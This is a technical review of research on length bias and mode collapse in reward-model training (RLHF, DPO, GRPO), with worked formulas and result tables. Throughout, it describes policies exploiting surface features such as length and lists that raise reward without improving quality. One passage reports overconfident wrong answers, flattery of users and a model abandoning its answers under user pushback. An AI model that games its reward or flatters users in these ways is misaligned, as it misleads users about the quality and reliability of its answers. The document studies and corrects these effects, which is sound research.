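### Habits that the labels barely show

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, found the same amplification in other features. They trained a summarising policy on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, in which the preferred summaries are slightly longer than the rejected ones. After training, the policy's summaries were twice as long, and so was the longest passage they shared with the original post.

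In a second task, an assistant came to use lists in roughly half its answers. Lists appeared in about 8 per cent of the answers in the training comparisons, and were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones.

Under the formula for the ideal policy, if an answer either has or lacks a feature, such as a list, training multiplies the odds of its appearing by exp(r/β), where r is the extra reward for having it. Raising the share of answers with a list from 8 to 50 per cent means multiplying the odds by 11.5. With β at 0.1, this takes only 0.24 extra points of reward, and a rater with that preference would choose the answer with the list only 56 per cent of the time. A developer who compared the average preferred answer with the average rejected one could easily miss such a small preference.

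Whether outputs became longer or shorter depended on the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with the source, the summaries became shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers, presumably because a short, vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

The team found that combining several reward models did less to prevent such effects with human labels than Coste and colleagues had reported with labels from a gold model. Five reward models, each pretrained from a different random starting point, had largely the same biases, and so did their average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result formally. Averaging removes errors that are independent between reward models but leaves the ones they share. In the worked example, the average of five reward models that each add 0.01 points per token still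 adds 0.01 points per token.

### DPO has no separate reward model but lengthens answers too

Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two collections in which preferred answers were barely longer than rejected ones (79.6 against 75.7 tokens for dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 for Reddit summaries). The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β gave longer answers, as expected from the formula. In one dialogue run, length almost doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data. When Singhal and colleagues tried DPO on their three collections, length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than with PPO.

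DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference model. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between this reward and length on the training answers, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the reward's variation on the trained policy's own answers. They concluded that DPO over-optimises in much the same way as PPO, by moving to answers unlike those in the data. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so raters never have a chance to reject the new, longer answers.

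Part of that correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. It is a sum over an answer's tokens, and on the policy's own answers each token adds a positive amount on average, because the average of the sum is β times a KL divergence. Longer answers would then tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the policy had learned nothing about length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also attributes long answers to a link between implicit reward and length that follows from DPO's objective, and reports answers 10 to 40 per cent shorter after weakening that link. Some of the growth under DPO may therefore come from the method itself rather than from the raters' choices.

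### Measurements from 2026

Newer reward models have not stopped answers from growing longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models to answer without writing out their reasoning first. Their reward model came from Skywork, which also made three of the four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant of PPO in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Automated judges scored the trained models on two standard sets of prompts.

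| Model and test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

Length at least doubled in every case, including the one where the score fell. A version of the training that reduced the reward for longer answers achieved equal or better scores at close to the original lengths, so most of the added text was verbosity by these judges' standard.

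*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found much less growth with the same Skywork reward model, in training that covered instruction following, writing and decision support. The average output rose by about 10 per cent, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 for GLM-4.7-Flash. These counts include the models' reasoning before each answer, so the answers may have grown by more or less. Here too the length was largely unnecessary, because adjusted training reached about the same average quality with roughly 30 per cent fewer tokens.

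Both studies used open models much smaller than the leading commercial assistants.

### Length that comes from the loss function

Some growth in answer length has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn mathematics from a program that scores a correct final answer 1 and any other answer 0. Answers also get longer in this kind of training. They traced part of this growth to a division in GRPO's loss, the quantity that training minimises. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign of deeper reasoning.

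GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. The original loss then divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages the longer answer's tokens a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the shorter ones are encouraged more strongly, so the model learns to write short correct answers and long wrong ones.

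To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original loss and with a corrected version that removes this division and a second one, which affects how much each question counts. Answers grew longer as reward rose under both losses, but after the gains in reward slowed, they kept growing under the original loss and largely stopped under the corrected one. The corrected loss also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. The remaining growth in length may be useful, since working through more steps can help a model reach the right answer.

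*RL in Name Only* (2025) reached the same diagnosis and found that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than models trained on correct ones alone. The effect can be small early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to grade-school problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212.

The division may account for some of the growth from 100 to 230 tokens in the 2023 PPO results on WebGPT. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, including TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues had used. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because PPO against the harmlessness reward model did not lengthen answers, and DPO, whose loss has no such division, did lengthen them. The loss Li and colleagues wrote down for their 2026 experiments doesn't contain the division either. Unless their software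 adds it, the doubling in those experiments probably came from the reward model.

Wang and colleagues classify verbosity as exploiting surface features that correlate with high scores. This fits the growth in answer length under learned reward models, but not the growth Liu and colleagues explained, where a long wrong answer scores no higher than a short one.

Long reasoning traces, the working that many current models write before they answer, are a separate matter. Training with checked answers can make them longer or shorter. When Li and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, its average output on the difficult AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens. On the easier MATH-500 problems it rose from 3,994 to 5,006, with accuracy unchanged at 92.1 per cent. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model, reports a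 similar waste of tokens, with output growing on easy questions that the model already answered perfectly at the first attempt. In GRPO, a group of answers that are all correct has no differences in reward, so it provides no training signal. The growth on such questions presumably carries over from harder ones, where longer working helps.

A long reasoning trace takes time and costs money, but it makes an answer verbose only if the user has to read it. A model can reason for 5,000 tokens and then reply in one line.

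## What happens when length is taken out of the reward

In the earlier worked example, a reward model that gives 0.01 points for each extra token moves the mean answer from 100 tokens to 260. If the developer removes that reward and changes nothing else, the mean should stay at 100. Correcting a reward model for length bias therefore also tests whether the bias makes answers longer. If it does, the corrected model should lead to shorter answers. If the added length was verbosity, the shorter answers should be at least as good.

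If a correction shortens answers, that is only weak evidence that the reward model made them long, because some corrections shorten answers whatever the cause. For example, a large enough penalty per token would shorten answers even if a fault in the loss function had made them long. It is stronger evidence if answers get shorter when only the reward model is corrected and the optimiser is unchanged.

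### Judging answers of different lengths

The judge of quality is usually a language model, which may itself favour longer answers. Many studies therefore report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a system would win if both answers were the same length. The estimate comes from a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length between the two answers.

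The adjustment is imperfect. Fein and colleagues point out that the statistical model fits it to all prompts together, although the effect of length varies from prompt to prompt. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model wrote answers at different requested lengths, and its length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23 to 29 per cent. If the judge preferred a long answer because it covered more, the adjustment may also remove deserved credit. An uncontrolled win rate gives long answers too much credit when the judge favours length for its own sake. The most convincing evidence that a correction works is a rise in the uncontrolled win rate while answers get shorter.

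### Early corrections

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training comparisons so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. Lamparth and colleagues, who surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, report the results.

| Collection | Loss of reward model accuracy | Correlation of score with length, before and after | Preferred to ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
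| WebGPT | 8.9 points | 0.72, −0.13 | not reported |
| Stack | 8.1 points | 0.55, −0.09 | 57% |
| RLCD | 6.9 points | 0.67, 0.62 | 44% |

The results matched the hypothesis only on Stack, where the correlation disappeared and simulated annotators preferred the new policy's answers. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model picked the preferred answer 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, as expected if the original had learned mostly length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so we can infer little from that experiment about what happens without it. Balancing stops length alone from predicting the label, but a reward model can still learn a feature that correlates with length, such as the number of points an answer makes.

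In another early approach, Park and colleagues changed DPO so that its ideal policy maximises the reward minus a fixed penalty per token. Answers became shorter, but on Reddit summaries with β at 0.05, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's preferred ones fell from about 56 to 45 per cent. Park and colleagues called the fall statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. GPT-4 may also have marked the summaries down for being short. In other settings, the win rate showed no clear change.

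The best early result came from a 2023 method in which a small second model absorbed the length bias while the reward model trained. The developers discarded the second model before PPO. According to the same survey, answers were shorter in all six configurations tested. Human judges evaluated one configuration and preferred the corrected policy's answers to ordinary PPO's 57 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

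### Separating length from quality during training

Later methods try to teach the reward model the difference between length and quality:

- ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to correlate with length and the other not to, and the developer discards the first before optimising the policy.
- RRM (2025) adds comparisons that contain answers to other prompts. A long, neatly formatted answer to the wrong question should lose, so length and format become less useful for predicting the winner.
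- Causal regularisation (2025) penalises the reward model when its scores have different distributions for answers with and without a feature. Matching the distributions is necessary for the reward to ignore the feature, but not sufficient.
- Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of answers designed to isolate the quality of the content from verbosity, and add them to the training comparisons.

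Most of these methods look good on their own tests. Lamparth and colleagues report that RRM raised a Gemma model's length-controlled win rate from 33 to 52 per cent with shorter answers, although the reward model's accuracy on reasoning problems fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Kim and colleagues' pairs raised the same win rate from 19 to 37 per cent for a small Llama-type model, also with shorter answers. Neither paper reports the uncertainty of these gains. The results for causal regularisation are harder to interpret. On film reviews, one version made the policy up to 21 points less accurate at producing the requested sentiment, but the training run may have failed.

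A fixed penalty, like ODIN's use of correlation, assumes that length has a linear effect on the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* drops that assumption. It first trains an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts the reward model's score from the number of tokens alone. Training then alternates between the two every eight steps, with the small network refitting its predictions to the reward model's scores and the reward model learning from the comparisons while avoiding correlation with those predictions. For the uncorrected reward model, the fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens or dips slightly. A constant penalty that suits short answers would therefore be too large for long ones.

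To compare corrections, the team used each reward model to relabel the same 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained a policy on each set of new labels with DPO. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against the starting model's.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-7B: tokens | Win rate | Length-controlled | Gemma2-9B: tokens | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 61.7% | 58.6% | 267 | 59.8% | 57.4% |
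| Fixed penalty | 227 | 62.9% | 57.7% | 250 | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 244 | 63.2% | 58.9% | 214 | 61.2% | 58.0% |
| Fitted curve | 174 | 67.3% | 62.2% | 189 | 61.6% | 59.5% |

This is close to an ideal test because only the reward model's labels changed. Answers became about 30 per cent shorter with the fitted curve, and even the win rate without length control rose. The paper gives no margins of error, so the small gains for Gemma could be due to chance.

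The corrected reward model was no better at predicting human choices overall. For Qwen, its accuracy rose from 56.9 to 65.7 per cent on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer and fell from 80.7 to 73.6 per cent where they had preferred the longer one. The paper describes the fall as the loss of a shortcut, because a model that always chose the longer answer would be right on all of those pairs. That is plausible, but accuracy would also fall if the correction had removed credit for detail that people wanted.

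### Correcting a finished reward model

Developers often use a reward model that somebody else trained, and retraining it is expensive. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects the model's scores instead. It estimates the typical score at each length by fitting a local regression to answers of similar length, then subtracts that estimate from each answer's score. This raised performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, so it also removes any credit that an answer deserves for its length.

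Fein and colleagues intervene inside the reward model. Just before scoring, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The team averages these points separately for long and short correct answers, and takes the direction from one average to the other, which they call a probe, as the model's representation of length. They then remove each answer's component along that direction, so the score depends less on length.

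Whether this raises or lowers the reward model's scores for long answers depends on its original bias. On the grade-school mathematics test, the newer reward models had scored long answers too low. With the probe removed, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the padded correct solution over the wrong one 75.5 per cent of the time, up from 56.2. Skywork-Qwen-8B improved from 71.0 to 81.4 per cent. Neither got noticeably worse at recognising concise correct solutions. The old DeBERTa model fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent on padded solutions because it no longer favoured them for their length.

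These scores are for fixed pairs, so the same researchers ran a best-of-64 test, reported in both of their papers, to see how a correction changes the answers a user would receive. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had written 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt in their correlation measurements, and the reward model chose one of them with the correction and one without it. The win rates below are length-controlled and compare each corrected choice with the uncorrected one, so 50 per cent means no difference.

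| Reward model | Correlation with length: uncorrected | After calibration | After probe | Win rate: calibration | Win rate: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

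When the researchers pooled answers across prompts, calibration worked as intended, cutting the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to a single prompt, however, it left all four newer models favouring shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer or shorter answers before. A correction fitted to pooled answers can therefore overshoot when best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt. On grade-school mathematics, calibration instead made the newer models favour longer solutions, and the share of AllenAI-Llama-8B's chosen answers that were correct fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

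The probe worked better, but the gains were small except for DeBERTa, the model with the strongest length bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had slightly favoured shorter answers, selected worse answers after the correction. The newer models had little preference for length to remove, at least among answers written by an untrained policy. Best-of-64 also explores far less than reinforcement learning, which can reach lengths that rarely appear among 64 samples.

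### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues raise the more general objection that removing one bias may redirect optimisation towards another, even when the correction passes its tests. They call this reward bias substitution. They assume that the reward model scores several surface features, such as length and confidence, that these features tend to occur together, and that the developer checks the correction on a fixed set of answers instead of on what the trained policy writes.

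The formula for the ideal policy shows how this could work. Suppose the reward is a sum of length, confidence and quality, each with its own weight, and the three are jointly normal among the reference model's answers. Removing a reward of a points per token changes the mean of any other feature by

−a · cov(length, feature) / β

where cov is the covariance among the reference model's answers. A model that hedges when it is unsure writes longer, less confident answers, so length and confidence have a negative covariance, and removing the length reward raises confidence. With the worked example's values and β at 0.1, a correlation of −0.2 would raise confidence by 0.8 standard deviations.

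The same covariance determines whether quality improves. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference models that differ only in how length relates to confidence and quality. The reward model, correction and benchmark answers are the same in all four cases, so the benchmark scores are also the same. Yet the correction raises quality with two of the reference models and lowers it with the other two. No score on fixed answers can therefore guarantee that a correction will improve quality, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. These cases prove that benchmark scores can fail to predict a correction's effect on quality, but not that this is common.

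"Redirect" is also a stronger word than the formula supports. The reward for confidence is the same before and after the correction, and the rise of 0.8 standard deviations only undoes a fall that the length reward had caused. If quality doesn't improve, Lamparth and colleagues classify any change in another spurious feature relative to the uncorrected policy, in either direction, as substitution, even when that feature has only returned to its normal level.

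Their main experiment goes beyond restoring normal response length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions, for which the policies also had to state their confidence.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Trivia accuracy | Stated confidence |
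|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 60% | 56% | 81% |
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

With the largest penalty, the policy became more confident and more often wrong, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Training without a penalty did not cause these problems. The penalty would have looked successful to a developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy.

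But this experiment tests a heavy length penalty more than the removal of a length bias. Training without the penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, with answers capped at 256, so there was little growth to undo. The largest penalty pushed answers to 22 tokens below the starting model's average. Its size was fixed in advance, with no attempt to match the credit the reward model actually gave to length. The explanation is also incomplete. Reward models do tend to penalise hedging, and shorter answers have less room for it, but a four-point rise in stated confidence doesn't explain a 15-point fall in trivia accuracy. The 95 per cent interval for that accuracy is wide, from 29 to 52 per cent. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model relied more on confidence in the trained policy's answers, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training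 prompts.

The prediction that a length penalty might also encourage flattery had weaker support. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute, answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty might favour them. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy abandoned its answer when a user objected, although the starting model already did so 72 per cent of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

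Published work doesn't show how common substitution is. Of the 30 works in the survey, five show quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve report gains in quality after training or selection but don't measure enough other features to rule out substitution, and the other thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on quality. These missing measurements are not evidence that substitution occurred. The argument would matter much less in practice if, with reference models from different families, corrections sized to the measured bias repeatedly improved quality without changing the trained policy's confidence, flattery or refusals. Lamparth and colleagues recommend much the same test.

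### How much of the growth disappears

The worry about over-correction began with the observation that raters sometimes want the longer answer. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) traces length bias to the mistaken assumption that people always want longer answers, and also tests a reward model that ignores length altogether. Its method keeps ODIN's two outputs but, instead of discarding the one for length, adds it back with a weight that depends on the prompt. An answer can then earn credit for length when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation, but not when it asks a factual question.

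Lamparth and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with PPO on WebGPT and had GPT-4o compare each corrected policy with the uncorrected one. GPT-4o judged some of the comparisons to be ties.

| Reward model | Mean tokens | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | | |
| Uncorrected | 261 | | |
| Balanced comparisons | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Weight set by prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

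Uncorrected training added 63 tokens to the average answer. With ODIN, the increase was 8 tokens, and the judge rated the two sets of answers similarly for quality. Since the starting model and the optimiser were the same, rewarding length probably caused most of the growth here. Balancing the comparisons overcorrected, making answers far shorter than the starting model's, and worse.

On prompts where raters had favoured the longer answer, both balancing and ODIN more than doubled the reward model's error rate, which the average does not show. The policy with the best record kept 30 of the 63 added tokens, which suggests that part of the growth was useful detail. That figure is only a rough guide to how much was useful, because each result comes from a single run, the comparison with ODIN was at a fixed training step instead of at equal length, and a language model judged the answers.

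The evidence that length bias in the reward model causes longer answers is weaker for recent reward models. Li and colleagues reversed most of the doubling in the length of their Qwen3 models' answers by changing how training used the reward, without changing the reward model itself. Their result therefore doesn't establish that the reward model's length bias caused the extra length.

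## Why maximising reward makes answers alike

Length bias is an error in the reward model that a developer can try to correct, but optimisation can make answers uniform even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, raters prefer the first 60 per cent of the time, and the reward model predicts that share exactly. Under strong optimisation, the ideal policy gives the first answer about 98 per cent of the time.

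Researchers call this outcome mode collapse, after the modes, or peaks, of a probability distribution. It results from sharpening, in which probability concentrates on answers that raters like only slightly better or that are only slightly more likely under the reference model.

### The odds between two answers

The ideal policy gives an answer the probability π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing the probability of answer A by that of answer B cancels Z:

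π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Let p be the share of choices that favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals p/(1 − p), the raters' odds in favour of A. The policy's odds are therefore

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If p is 0.6, those odds are 1.5 to 1. With equal reference odds and β at 1, the policy gives A 60 per cent of the time, as often as raters would choose it. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The table shows how often the policy gives A for other values, also with equal reference odds.

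| Raters who choose A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the same relation for both RLHF and DPO. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises preferences to a power between 10 and 100. These powers apply only if the reward stays on the Bradley–Terry scale, because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing β.

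Real prompts have many possible answers, and small differences in score add up. Suppose the reference model gives ten answers equally often, and each scores 0.1 points above the next. Raters would choose each one over the next only 52.5 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the highest-scoring answer still gets 63 per cent of the probability, and the top three get 95 per cent. With β at 0.01, the highest-scoring answer gets more than 99.99 per cent.

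Sharpening matters most when the most preferred approach is wrong. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem for which 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40 per cent use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a sharpened policy may try classical methods on every attempt and never solve the problem.

### Equally good answers keep their old odds

When raters have no preference between A and B, the policy keeps the reference model's odds of A over B, whatever the value of β. Such ties are common in mathematics, where a checking program gives every correct answer the same reward.

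Suppose the reference model solves a problem by the usual method 45 per cent of the time, by a rarer method 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Ideal training with a very small β removes the failures, so the model uses the usual method 90 per cent of the time and the rarer one 10 per cent. Both methods become twice as common, so the usual one is still used nine times as often, even though the rarer one is just as good.

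GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive both results and also find the point at which a better but rarer answer catches up. The two answers become equally likely when

β = (r(B) − r(A)) / log(π₀(A) / π₀(B))

In their simulation, B had a reward of 1 and A had 0.75, but the reference model gave A about 6.7 times as often as B. By the formula, the policy should give both equally often at β = 0.132, and the more likely answer changed from A to B between 0.15 and 0.10. Optimisation can therefore increase variety for a while, by making good but rare answers more common. But when β is well below 0.132, the policy almost always gives B. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward 0.1 higher makes an answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that the reference model gave equally often.

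### The penalty, the reference model or the reward itself

Four theoretical papers agree that variety can disappear even when the reward is right, but they locate the fault in different places.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the bias to the reference model. Without the KL penalty, a 51 to 49 preference is enough for the policy to give the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, the policy inherits the reference model's leanings. Even with β at 1, it matches the raters' shares only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. If the reference model gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the policy gives A 93 per cent of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model leans so far towards one answer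 that the policy effectively stops giving the one the minority prefers.

Xiao and colleagues looked for this in pairs of answers sampled from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models' odds were mostly extreme, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect the odds are extreme because of length, since a text's probability shrinks with every token. If so, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a user's chance of seeing an idea depends on the combined probability of all the wordings that express it, even though each exact wording of a long answer is improbable.

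Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty because it does two jobs with one weight. The KL divergence can be split into

KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is large when the policy gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Lowering β lets the policy move away from the reference model, but it also lowers the incentive for variety. This is a flaw in how the penalty works, but it would be misleading to blame the penalty for the collapse, because without it the policy would have no incentive for variety.

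GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the reward, the reference model and β together define a target distribution, which has little variety under common settings. Better optimisation only brings the policy closer to that target. They also reject the popular remedy of measuring the divergence in the opposite direction (the forward KL divergence). This changes the target, but equally rewarded answers keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model. Xiao and colleagues likewise find that the reference model's bias persists under any f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL.

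*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) nevertheless proposes other f-divergences as a remedy for models that learn from checked answers. These models often solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer within many attempts. The two positions are compatible because a different divergence only changes how steeply probability rises with reward. That may slow the narrowing, but it can't raise the probability of a rare answer relative to a common one with the same reward.

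Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and blame the practice of maximising average reward. They study what happens during training instead of where it should end. In their simplified model, each answer i has its own adjustable score, from which the policy computes its probability pᵢ. Its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. As training follows the gradient of the average reward, the log of the odds between two answers changes at the rate

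pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Because each advantage is multiplied by the answer's current probability, common answers gain faster than equally good rare ones. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 50 per cent of the time, another correct answer 10 per cent of the time and wrong answers 40 per cent of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. Multiplying by probability gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the common answer and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the rare one, a difference of 0.16.

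TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had already suspected that the update rule contributes to mode collapse. They proposed a different way to calculate the advantage, which moves the policy by only a fixed amount. In tests with neural networks, the policy did not collapse, but it was unclear whether training would converge.

With a KL penalty, the full objective has a single best policy, in which equally rewarded answers keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference model. Because the penalty pulls the balance back towards those odds, Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable, and that the penalty merely opposes it, is too strong for the full objective. The feedback also depends on having worse answers to displace. If only the two correct answers remained, both advantages would be zero and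 the odds would stop changing.

Their account helps explain a result that the ideal solution can't. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. The formula predicts that the model will still produce both numbers, in the same proportions as before training. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. A run that ended with only 2 would contradict the formula outright, because equal rewards can't reverse the reference model's preference. The outcome evidently depends on how training proceeds as well as on the ideal solution.

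Researchers also disagree about what a policy should do instead. Xiao and colleagues want it to give answers in the same proportions as raters prefer them, so a 60 to 40 preference would produce a 60 to 40 split of answers. Slocum and colleagues treat this as the benchmark for fair representation. GX-Chen and colleagues want every answer above a quality threshold to be equally likely. Sinha and colleagues want an answer's probability to be proportional to its reward, which makes sense when a checking program gives 1 or 0. It doesn't work for Bradley–Terry scores, which can be negative and have no meaningful zero.

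### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

The penalty is often credited with protecting variety. For example, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses it with an entropy bonus and discusses both as ways to avoid mode collapse. One argument is that the ideal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce.

That is true, since an exponential is never zero, but a policy can satisfy this guarantee and still have almost no variety that a user would notice. In the 60 to 40 example with β at 0.1, answer B keeps 1.7 per cent of the probability, so someone who asks ten times has about a one in six chance of seeing it. If raters favour A by 80 to 20, B appears about once in a million attempts.

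The penalty preserves variety if β is large enough, but it also makes bad answers more likely. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, stronger penalties kept more of the high-reward answers but left more probability on low-reward ones.

Some developers may also apply a weaker penalty than they intended. Training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of doing so. When the model trains on its own fresh answers, only one of the four gives a gradient that is correct on average. Another gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect at any β. The version that GRPO made popular trained stably, but its gradient is biased and doesn't optimise the stated objective. The two-answer formula therefore describes the objective developers intend, and only approximates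 the result of training.

### Separate weights for variety and familiarity

Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight α and maximises

E[r] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

The ideal policy becomes proportional to π₀^(β/α) · exp(r/α). Setting α equal to β gives the usual solution. In the 60 to 40 example with β at 0.1, raising α to 0.2 turns odds of 58 to 1 into 7.6 to 1, and raising it to 1 restores 60 to 40.

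The reference model keeps the text readable, but the exponent β/α also weakens its influence. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, a text that is a billion times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only about eight times less likely, if their rewards are equal. Xiao and colleagues had a severe form of this problem with their first objective, which rewarded entropy without a reference model. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B's output, which is low for text that a model predicts well, rose from about 7 to 2,344. They attribute this to the enormous number of possible token sequences, nearly all of them meaningless.

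They then rewarded entropy only for text that the reference model finds reasonably likely. The gap between the preferences of the policy and those of the reward model fell by 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B. This shows that the new objective works as designed, but the gap doesn't measure whether readers would notice more variety.

Slocum and colleagues tested variety more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a public collection of preferences and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with the usual way to get more varied output, which is to raise the temperature so that each token choice is more random. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure. It also beat three refinements of temperature sampling in six of the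 nine.

The researchers also asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. Both sample stories from the ordinary DPO model featured a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into non-words and fragments of code. The new method's stories featured a Dr. Alanna and a Dr. Emma Hughes, in readable but slightly confused prose.

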